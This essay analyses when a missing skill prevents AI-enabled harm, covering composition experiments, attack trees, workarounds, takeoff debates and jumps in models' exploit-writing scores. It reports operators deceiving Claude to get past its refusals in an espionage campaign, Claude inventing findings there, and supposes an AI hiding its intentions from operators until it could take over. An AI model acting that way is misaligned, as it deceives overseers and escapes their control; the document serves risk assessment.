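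Experiments that train models on separate skills give stronger evidence. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. The problems were small programming exercises, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. One copy of a model practised single operations. Another practised sequences of them and had to keep track of how the list changed. Both copies trained for the same number of steps.

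Training on single operations improved the model's performance on those operations but helped little or not at all with mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. The pattern appeared in three models from different developers, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It was strongest in a task where the model had to work out several branches and then merge the results. All the versions were nearly perfect at the individual steps of that task, but as the problems grew longer, the score of the version trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the full task.

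He and colleagues explain this with a limit on how often a sequence can fail:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C_T \times \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the error rate on single steps, and *C_T* measures how well single-step practice covers the situations that arise in a sequence of *T* steps. With ideal coverage, *C_T* equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1 percent error rate fails at most 30 percent of 30-step sequences. If some situation is ten times rarer in single-step practice than in the sequence, the limit rises to 300 percent and no longer excludes any failure rate. Where branches merge, the model may face several possible next steps at once, which never happens in a single-step exercise, so it can fail even if it scores perfectly on single steps.

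In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69 percent on separate skills after reinforcement learning, but failed in almost all cases on problems that needed two of them together. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that part of the difficulty is recognising that a task combines skills and matching each known skill to the right step.

The last missing skill may not be on anyone's list of steps. The invented fraud system could pass separate tests of choosing victims, writing, talking and moving money, and still fail because it doesn't retain what it wrote in the letter during the phone call. A tester who multiplied the four scores would overestimate the danger. If the developer later trained the system to carry information from one step to the next, the danger could rise quickly while all four scores stayed the same.

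### How cheaply reinforcement learning can add it

Several studies suggest that a model that already has the component skills needs little training to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models first learned the single skills and then needed less than 10 percent of the available composite examples to handle combinations more generally. This is compatible with the findings of He and colleagues, since their single-skill models had no practice on combinations. Some practice on whole tasks seems necessary, but perhaps not much.

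Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show in *Select and Improve* that models with different skills can get similar test scores. They taught a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations and others for the unknown starting number. One version learned to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three got about 80 percent of the puzzles right.

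The researchers then gave each version reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60 percent and the backwards-only version at about 50. The version with both methods quickly passed 95 percent, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. Its overall score had not stood out before this training, although it was much closer to mastering the task because it lacked only the ability to choose between methods.

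Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or just makes better use of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learned to nest operations on strings of letters, and they count such combinations as new skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods of reasoning in their experiments, only better choice and execution of methods the model had already learned. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that the improvement on unfamiliar problems comes from recombining familiar steps. The distinction matters little for assessing harm, because a system that begins to complete a dangerous task is newly dangerous whether it gained a skill or learned to use the ones it had.

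The studies also don't all measure the same thing. Repeating a known operation more times is different from joining operations in a new pattern, and *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes confuse the two. A model that only handles longer chains has become more reliable, as in case B, whereas one that can join skills in new patterns may suddenly become able to do many tasks.

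### From toy tasks to frontier systems

Small models may have more trouble combining skills than large ones. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain neural networks on tasks that combined modules from a set, for instance three out of 16, and tested them on combinations left out of training. Larger networks did better, as did networks trained on a wider variety of tasks. The number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible ones, so a network didn't need training on most combinations to handle the rest. The training data still had to cover the modules well. Consistent with the missing-skill claim, a network generally failed at every task that used a module absent from its training.

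These networks learned mathematical functions and were not language models. If the result carries over to language models, their inability to combine skills will protect people less as developers train larger systems on more varied data. Reinforcement learning may have the same effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding models to its use on mathematics, programming and software problems. These problems usually require several skills at once, and He and colleagues found that practice on whole tasks improved both the combination and its parts. He and colleagues left out models that already had heavy training in reasoning, so the large gap they measured may not exist in the most capable systems.

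Other differences could make real tasks harder than toy ones. Liu and colleagues' tasks mostly need an answer of a word or two, and the model never has to recover from a mistake or deal with a person trying to stop it. Real tasks also don't come with a known list of parts. Okawa and colleagues compare their pictures to the mice and flies used in neuroscience, which help researchers form hypotheses but don't establish what happens in people. When they moved to photographs of faces, described by gender, smile and hair colour, the expected order held only partly, and the model produced one unseen combination before it had learned the training combinations.

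The experiments show that a model can have every component skill and still fail at the whole task. They don't show how often this happens in frontier systems, how long it lasts, or how a change would look from outside a company. The researchers could follow a skill through many stages of one training run, but the public usually sees only the finished versions. An ability that improved gradually over months of training can therefore seem to arrive on the day the model is released.

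## Ways around a missing skill

In the invented fraud, the criminal could get around the system's missing phone skill by making the call personally. To judge whether a missing skill prevents a harm, testers have to look at every route to that harm, including those that don't use the skill.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to draw these routes. The attacker's goal is the root of the tree, and the branches are ways to reach it. In Schneier's example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud. The idea is older than Schneier's article, and the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013)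 credits the first such tree to Weiss.

The tree is useful because the values of its branches determine the value of the goal. If each branch is either possible or impossible, an OR node is possible when at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If each branch has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The cheapest way to open Schneier's safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Schneier then supposes that the owner raises this person's pay, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead. Once the bribe costs more than the thugs, further pay rises add no protection.

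Schneier made the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but an attacker had several easier ways to read the messages without breaking the encryption. Being bad at codebreaking would therefore not make an AI system any safer if it could use one of those easier methods.

### Path sets and cut sets

Suppose an employee wants to get into her office building on a Sunday. She has to open the front door and switch off the alarm. She can open the door with her own key, or a colleague who is already inside the lobby can open it for her. Only the right code switches off the alarm. In the notation of attack trees:

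enter = (own key OR colleague) AND alarm code

A *path set* is a set of skills or resources that together suffice for the goal. This example has two small ones, the key with the code and the colleague with the code. A *cut set* is a set of skills or resources whose loss blocks every route. The code is a cut set by itself, and the key and the colleague form another. She can get in without her key if the colleague is there, but she can't get in without the code.

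A single missing skill holds back a danger completely only if it is a cut set by itself, meaning that every route to the danger requires it, as with the alarm code. If an AI system lacks only a skill like the key, the danger already exists, and gaining that skill adds a second route.

If testers forget a route when drawing the tree, the system looks safer than it is. For example, someone who didn't know about the colleague would call the key indispensable. If testers forget a step, the system looks more dangerous than it is. Schneier's remedy was to keep handing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, though he admitted that one can always miss an attack.

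### How a workaround changes the jump

A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of the first two steps of a three-step task, but never at the third, never completes the task. If its success rate at the third step rises to 90 percent, it completes the task 73 percent of the time.

Now suppose a criminal has a workaround for the third step that succeeds 30 percent of the time. He and the system together complete the task in 24 percent of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) before the system has the third skill at all. When the skill arrives, he can still use the workaround whenever the system fails at that step. They then get past it 93 percent of the time and complete the task in 75 percent of attempts. In general,

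$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[1-(1-p_3)(1-w)\right]$$

where *w* is the success rate of the workaround.

| Workaround succeeds | Whole task, third skill at 0% | Whole task, third skill at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 73% |
| 5% of the time | 4% | 73% |
| 30% of the time | 24% | 75% |
| 80% of the time | 65% | 79% |

Like repeated attempts, workarounds introduce some of the danger earlier and make the later jump smaller. A poor workaround barely reduces the jump, while a good one introduces most of the danger before the missing skill arrives.

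The figures in the last column assume that the two methods fail independently and that the criminal can try one after the other. If a failed phone call makes the bank freeze the account, he has to choose one method, and the total stays at 73 percent. The 24 percent figure doesn't depend on either assumption, because at that stage the workaround is his only way past the third step.

A workaround can also be slow. If a hired caller makes twenty calls a day and the system could make thousands, the new skill may multiply the number of victims by hundreds, mainly through the higher volume of calls, even though it only triples the success rate per call.

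Testers often require a system to do the whole task itself. In this example they would record a jump from 0 to 73 percent, while the criminal's success rate rose from 24 to 75 percent. They would therefore underestimate the early danger and overestimate how much the criminal's chance of success per attempt had risen.

### What attackers use in place of a skill

The most obvious substitute for a missing skill is money. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, part of a handbook on securing servers, explains that the costs in its example tree assume an attacker who hires others for each task, and that a skilled attacker's costs might be very different. For an attacker with money, a missing skill makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described several such purchases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal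 with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware to customers, who didn't have to write any code. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal actor who used commercial services to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Criminals can also buy stolen access to AI models from brokers.

Other substitutes include ready-made software, a second AI model and an easier victim. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an investigation by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a case that involved all three. In about five weeks in early 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium technical skill got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers looked for devices that the owners had secured badly, and Amazon's investigators saw no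 sign that they exploited flaws in the devices themselves. The attackers used well-known open-source tools and AI models from at least two companies, one mainly for planning and writing software and another for help when they were stuck inside a particular network.

The AI-written plans were technically accurate, but the attackers couldn't adapt them when conditions differed, and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. When they met good defences, they moved on to other targets. Trying many targets made up for lacking the skill to defeat any particular one.

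An attacker can also settle for a lesser goal. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. This kind of extortion doesn't require locking the victims' computers or finding a buyer for the data.

Switching to an easier target or a lesser goal helps only attackers who don't need a specific result. A thief who will take anyone's money can change victims, but a spy who needs one ministry's files can't, so the spy may be unable to avoid a step that the thief can skip.

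### How people filled the gaps in a spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of total effort.

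| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | very little | chose them |
| Reconnaissance | nearly all | gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | nearly all | approved the move to active exploitation |
| Using stolen credentials | most | reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting and sorting data | nearly all | approved what to take |
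| Keeping records | all | none |

In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, which involved extracting data, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. If people also worked outside Claude, they did a larger share of the work than these figures show.

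Only some of the human work is evidence of missing skills. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so someone had to check the results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But a spy agency may want to choose its own targets and approve each escalation even if an AI system could do both well. People also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work, but they did this to get past its training to avoid harmful tasks, not to make up for a lack of ability.

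The group may also have worked around the difficulty of combining skills, which can stop a model that has every component skill. Its software kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next, and gathered results across sessions. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, while the median actor used 16, but several actors whom the researchers rated low-risk used more than 30. The researchers concluded that the group stood out for how it linked the steps together.

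Most of the other actors used AI for preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 69 percent used it to develop tools, but only 6.5 percent used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in. Some of the rest may have done that stage themselves or with ordinary software, and others may never have got that far. The counts don't separate these two groups, so we can't tell from them how often people completed that stage without AI.

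By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the campaign's methods had spread to every type of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could download similar software. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common such operations are.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

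Forecasters disagree about how far to trust a long list of required steps. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, which came to about 2 percent overall. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016, and prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance, compared with the 25 percent that Silver's figures implied for the remaining two.

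Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues, in a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that forecasters don't adjust later odds enough for success at earlier stages. A candidate who has won four unlikely contests, for example, is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Forecasters also overlook other ways of reaching a stage, and they avoid very high and very low probabilities. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look improbable by listing more stages. If the forecaster never gives a stage more than 90 percent, an event with twenty stages gets at most a 12 percent chance, however likely it is.

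The worst example Yudkowsky gave was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that doctors of the future could revive a person frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes. He found only one main route, and gave physical revival, the alternative he took most seriously, less than a 0.1 percent chance. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of stages to estimate how many people will become customers, and do much better than by guessing the total. But businesses can measure each stage on the people who reached it, and they design the route customers take, which nobody does for a fraudster.

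*Disjunctive* arguments about AI risk rest on there being many routes to catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objects to discussing only one story, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and takes over the world, because critics could fairly point out how many details had to come true. He argues that the system needs only the abilities that matter for serious harm, and suggests manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. It may not need to escape, since its owners might release it to make money or because they trust it. A company might also keep it confined but follow all its advice because nobody wants to risk their job by disagreeing. A system that can't take over the world might still cause a catastrophe with ten million deaths.

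In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated conditional probabilities of between 16 and 95 percent for a series of steps and multiplied them to get 0.4 percent. Their target was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they stressed is a much higher bar than "cheap but uneven AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with gaps in its abilities. Meeting that target requires nearly every ability used in valuable work, while many harms require far fewer. Even if the estimate is right, it therefore implies little about how soon AI could be dangerous.

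Disjunctive reasoning has its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. If twenty routes each have an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. That chance is only 5 percent if the routes all succeed or fail together, and zero if they share a step that nobody can do. Each of Sotala's scenarios also needs several things to happen together, so adding more scenarios raises the estimated risk only a little if they depend on the same unlikely event.

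Multiplying guessed probabilities for a long list of stages usually gives too low an answer, as Yudkowsky argues, especially when someone is trying to get past the obstacles. Kaufman is right that multiplication works when there is one main route and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For a dangerous task, testers should multiply along each route and then combine the results, accounting for the steps the routes share. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly reject multiplying a single set of factors to cover all AI risks. They argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one route, but anyone who claims that overall risk is lower must also check the alternatives.

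A zero in the multiplication can also come from missing information. When Guru and colleagues scored the risk from each banned account, they added the factors, because multiplying them would have given zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. They wanted to find accounts that deserved attention, not to predict which attacks would succeed. For a prediction, multiplication is still right within a route, but testers should enter zero for a step only if they have evidence that the attacker can neither do it nor get around it.

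### Who has tried to do without the step?

Testers can find that evidence by checking who has tried to skip the step and what happened. A single success shows that the step isn't necessary for that goal. For example, the attackers whom AWS investigated got into more than 600 security devices without exploiting a flaw in them, a step that someone listing the stages of a large break-in campaign might have included. However, the attackers wrote in their own notes that one victim's most important systems were well protected and had no exploitable weaknesses. They could get into many networks without the step, but apparently couldn't reach some particular systems without it.

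A failure is weaker evidence, and its weight depends on who failed and how hard they tried. Failures by low-skilled criminals reveal little about what a state agency could do. The actor who paid for puzzle-solving services is a better test, having already stolen data from other companies. This actor wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and, according to Anthropic, tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. That is fair evidence that such an attacker couldn't get around Anthropic's controls in 2026, but it comes from only one attacker, and Anthropic was reporting on its own defences.

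If nobody has tried to work around a missing skill, testers know very little about whether it can be done. The operators in Anthropic's cases kept people in charge of choosing targets and reviewing stolen data, so their campaigns can't show whether an attack without those people would have failed. Old failures also become weaker evidence as tools improve and prices fall, and Schneier warned that the values in an attack tree change over time. Testers can make their own attempt by giving a system the cheapest substitute a criminal could obtain for its weakest step, perhaps a bought tool or ten minutes of a person's time. If the system then completes the task in 24 percent of attempts, the lack of that skill was preventing only part of the danger.

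## Whether unfinished capabilities cause smaller harms first

A criminal who uses an AI system to commit fraud and succeeds in 24 percent of attempts is already harming people, and the police can learn from those cases before the system gains its last missing skill. Whether other dangerous capabilities would also cause smaller harms first depends on how the harm grows as a capability nears completion.

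With *graded harm*, half the capability does roughly half the damage. For example, a vandal who can reach only half the shop windows in a street breaks half as many. *Threshold harm* happens only when the capability is complete, just as a prisoner can't escape through a tunnel that stops a metre short of the fence.

A task that works like the tunnel on each attempt can still cause smaller harms first if enough people attempt it. In case A, improving one weak skill raised the success rate from 1.6 to 73 percent. If the task is a fraud that criminals attempt 10,000 times a month, about 160 people a month lose money before the improvement and about 7,300 afterwards. The police can therefore study cases from the weaker system before the increase. If instead a single group attempts the task once a year, there is about a 97 percent chance that it fails two years in a row before the improvement.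 After the improvement, it will probably succeed at its next attempt.

Failed attempts can also serve as warnings without hurting anyone, if somebody notices and reports them. In the invented example, the people who hung up on the fraud system could have told the bank about the strange calls.

### The missing-gear argument

The dispute over early harms grew out of an older one about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that general intelligence might resemble "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". His evidence was that humans and chimpanzees share 95 percent of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, yet differ enormously in what they can do.

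He called this only a light suggestion. Humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many complex changes to build up, so the difference could come from a cascade of changes. He also pointed out that evolution can't literally leave out one gear from a machine designed around it, presumably because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. AI developers can come closer to doing so, because ordinary product work may give a system most of the skills needed for fraud before anyone adds the last one.

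The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear, which can be a small piece that takes no conceptual breakthrough, from the "secret sauce", one great insight that makes general intelligence possible. People often confuse the two. The page also describes a broader idea, the *payoff threshold*, a level of ability at which usefulness jumps for whatever reason. An AI system might be useless for AI research at one level and helpful at a slightly higher one because it can now automate some part of the work. According to the page, Yudkowsky's writings are ambiguous about which of these he expects.

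Evidence that AI advances through many small improvements counts against the idea that one large breakthrough will drive most progress, but any of those small improvements could supply the last missing skill in a dangerous task.

### Do worse versions come first?

The best-known reply is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He expected an AI system slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one to transform the world almost as much. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

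Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He expected AI's usefulness to grow smoothly because developers try to make it useful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that one can always find a slightly worse precursor but denied that its effect must be only slightly smaller. A system built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not perform 95 percent as well. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance.

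Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows if each is 1.001 times the size. After 10,000 generations, the shrinking reaction has less than 0.01% of its original neutrons, while the growing one has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. The jump here comes from feedback rather than from the arrival of a missing skill. He thinks self-improving AI would behave similarly.

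He also argued that someone with a partial capability may decide not to use it. An AI system that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions would expect its operators to catch it, so it would wait until it could hide everything. People can reason the same way. Yudkowsky observed that the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, didn't have to come after a smaller attack in which one light aircraft killed a hundred.

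These examples show that harm can grow out of proportion to capability, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky said he was only giving possible scenarios to prove Christiano's inference invalid. But Christiano's argument is also less reassuring than it first appears. He remarked that features of a technology that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. Developers are trying to make AI useful, not good at fraud, so even on his view, an AI system's ability to defraud people could jump while its usefulness grew smoothly.

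### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected records of 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, to find out how often technologies jump. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year when it stood at 600, and it reached 800 five years later, the extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years.

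They found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Many of these trends were too short or irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. They had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

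Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measurements, including those closer to the purpose of the work. This fits Christiano's remark about features that nobody is trying to improve. An AI system's ability to do a particular harm is usually such a feature.

Four of the ten big events were new ways of crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The explanation of the flight in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) closely matches the missing-skill argument. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached around 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes still lacked the last missing skill, a range of about 1,600 miles,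 and they kept getting faster for 16 years before they had it. When a plane made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, those gains in speed all took effect at once, and it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Both sides of the takeoff debate can cite this case. Worse planes came first and had many uses, and the plane that crossed in 1919 was itself a modified bomber. But the earlier planes were no use to anyone who cared only about crossing the Atlantic. Similarly, a telegraph cable that stops halfway across delivers no messages, even though telegraphs had been in use on land for years. So a technology can be useful at many stages of its development while one particular result stays out of reach until the end. Someone worried about that result would have learned more from the range and speed of planes than from the record for ocean crossings. Grace thinks that people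 following the trend in rockets could plausibly have predicted the missile jump, since a missile that flies far enough to cross an ocean has to fly extremely fast.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that the payoff-threshold argument "currently seems weak". Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times more to reach that speed, and would charge accordingly. The first such gun would bring a jump in bullet speed but not much of one in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions.

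This is a good reason to doubt sudden jumps in profit, but a weaker reason to doubt sudden jumps in harm. The gun makers know where the threshold is and pay to reach it. But a skill that criminals get as a by-product of ordinary product work may cost them very little compared with the damage it makes possible. A bomb that is poor value for money still harms its victims, although a high price limits who can build one.

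AI Impacts also considers whether uneven skills could cause sudden jumps. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars arrive. The researchers reply that large jumps are rare even though one process often replaces another. They add that people can usually adopt the strong skills early, as drivers did with computer navigation. A criminal could likewise use an AI system's strong skills early by doing himself what the system can't. But the researchers admit that some strengths can't be used this way, such as a computer's speed, which doesn't help a human driver who still has to steer.

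### The last puzzle piece

The debate resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's story, an AI system takes over the world by combining several abilities, including persuasion, AI research, designing viruses and copying itself out of its developer's control. The philosopher Will MacAskill and others objected that such abilities are unlikely to appear suddenly and with little warning, because AI has been improving gradually.

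One defender of the story replied in 2026 that the objection rests on confusing a system's general ability, which rises gradually, with what the system can get done, which may rise suddenly. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year for decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. According to the defender, a grandmaster who could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90 percent ten years later. If several dangerous abilities each pass a threshold in this way, an ordinary improvement could supply the last one missing.

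The chess example is less sudden than it sounds. By the standard Elo formula, a player's expected score falls from 90 percent to 10 percent when the rating gap shifts by about 760 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. Weaker players had also been losing to computers long before grandmasters did. The defender's other main example is AI coding, where agents went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to doing much of a programmer's work that November. That was quick, but programmers had been using weaker coding assistants since 2021.

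The defender conceded that the abilities might arrive at different times or in different models, and that researchers could then study each one before the set was complete. But a delay may not help much, because the other abilities keep improving while one lags behind. As in case A, the last skill adds more when the others are strong, so a longer wait makes the jump larger. The wait also gives people extra years to see what the other skills can do and prepare for them, if they know which ones to watch. The defender doubted that people know this, and was also unsure how anyone would respond if they learned that a system had become, say, superhumanly persuasive.

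AI research is a special case because a system that is good at it could help remove its own remaining weaknesses. The gaps between the other abilities might then close quickly.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. In comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied believing that everything will be fine as long as AI keeps to its current trends, and he accepted that change could be very fast, over months to years. Clara Collier, who also reviewed the book, says in a passage quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety. She objects to the claim that every current plan must fail. *Continuity Assumptions* points out that a steep but continuous cliff looks like a step from a distance. The word "gradual" covers both a six-month change and a ten-year one, and that difference is what matters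 to a bank or a government.

### Which dangers show themselves early

Early small harms are more likely with some kinds of danger than with others.

| | Small harms likely first | Small harms unlikely first |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one success | small, such as one person's savings | most of the total damage at once |
| People who try | many, with different aims | one patient group |
| Targets | anyone, from careless to well protected | one particular target |
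| Cost of a failed attempt | low, so people keep trying | high, because it exposes the attacker |
| Partial tools | criminals will pay for them | nobody wants them until they are complete |

Ordinary fraud fits the left-hand column on every row. The choice of targets matters because attackers who can pick easier ones can do some harm with limited skill, so harm grows gradually as their skill improves instead of starting at a single threshold. The low-skilled group that AWS investigated could switch to badly defended networks, so it still did damage that investigators could study. A spy who can't change targets has no easier victims to practise on, and an early attempt could ruin a later one.

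Christiano's argument predicts many early, imperfect AI products, but if those products are harmless office tools, they hurt no one and so give no warning. For a market to produce early harm, someone must profit from a harmful capability that is still unfinished, like the criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Many dangers have features from both columns. An AI system that waits until it can hide everything from its operators belongs in the right column, because it is a single patient actor with a lot to lose if it fails. But people may also be running thousands of copies of less careful systems, and some of those may act too early and get caught. Yudkowsky doubts that such early signs would help. A system might first show concealment by avoiding things its operators would object to, and he expects the operators to be pleased with its good behaviour.

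People can also draw the wrong lesson from small harms. A bank that repays 160 defrauded customers every month may come to treat the cost as a normal business expense. The fraud is a warning, but the bank can't tell from its monthly figures that an improvement in one skill could multiply them by 45.

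## Jumps in computer attack ability between model generations

Several tests of computer attack record how far each attempt got, so they show a developing danger in more detail than a count of victims does. Testers can use these records to investigate whether each jump occurred because the model gained one skill, improved slightly at every step, or faced a different test.

Someone attacking a program first finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw that could let someone misuse the program, and then builds an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to take control. To take over a network, the attacker also has to move from one computer to the next.

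### Gradual progress up to early 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' attack skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely do beginner-level exercises two years before that evaluation, and none could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert-level exercises 73 percent of the time.

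Researchers have also measured time horizons for attack tasks, much as METR does for software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the results of the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in that study succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours. AISI, which uses an 80 percent success rate, estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

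These trends average over many tasks. They would look smooth even if each task went from impossible to easy within one model generation, as long as different tasks did so at different times.

### The Firefox test

In early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. The researchers then had the model try to exploit the vulnerabilities it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. The researchers concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but thought the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

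About a month later, on 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had written 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes a standard version of the test that allows a more careful comparison. It has 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. In each trial, the model must choose a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card's results, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of the 250 trials (0.8 percent). Since it also did badly on this version, a change in the test can't explain the jump.

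The test also gives half marks for partial control of the program, which shows where attempts stopped. Anthropic has since run the same test on newer models, and its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 gives the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit | Working exploits as a share of trials with partial control |
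|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
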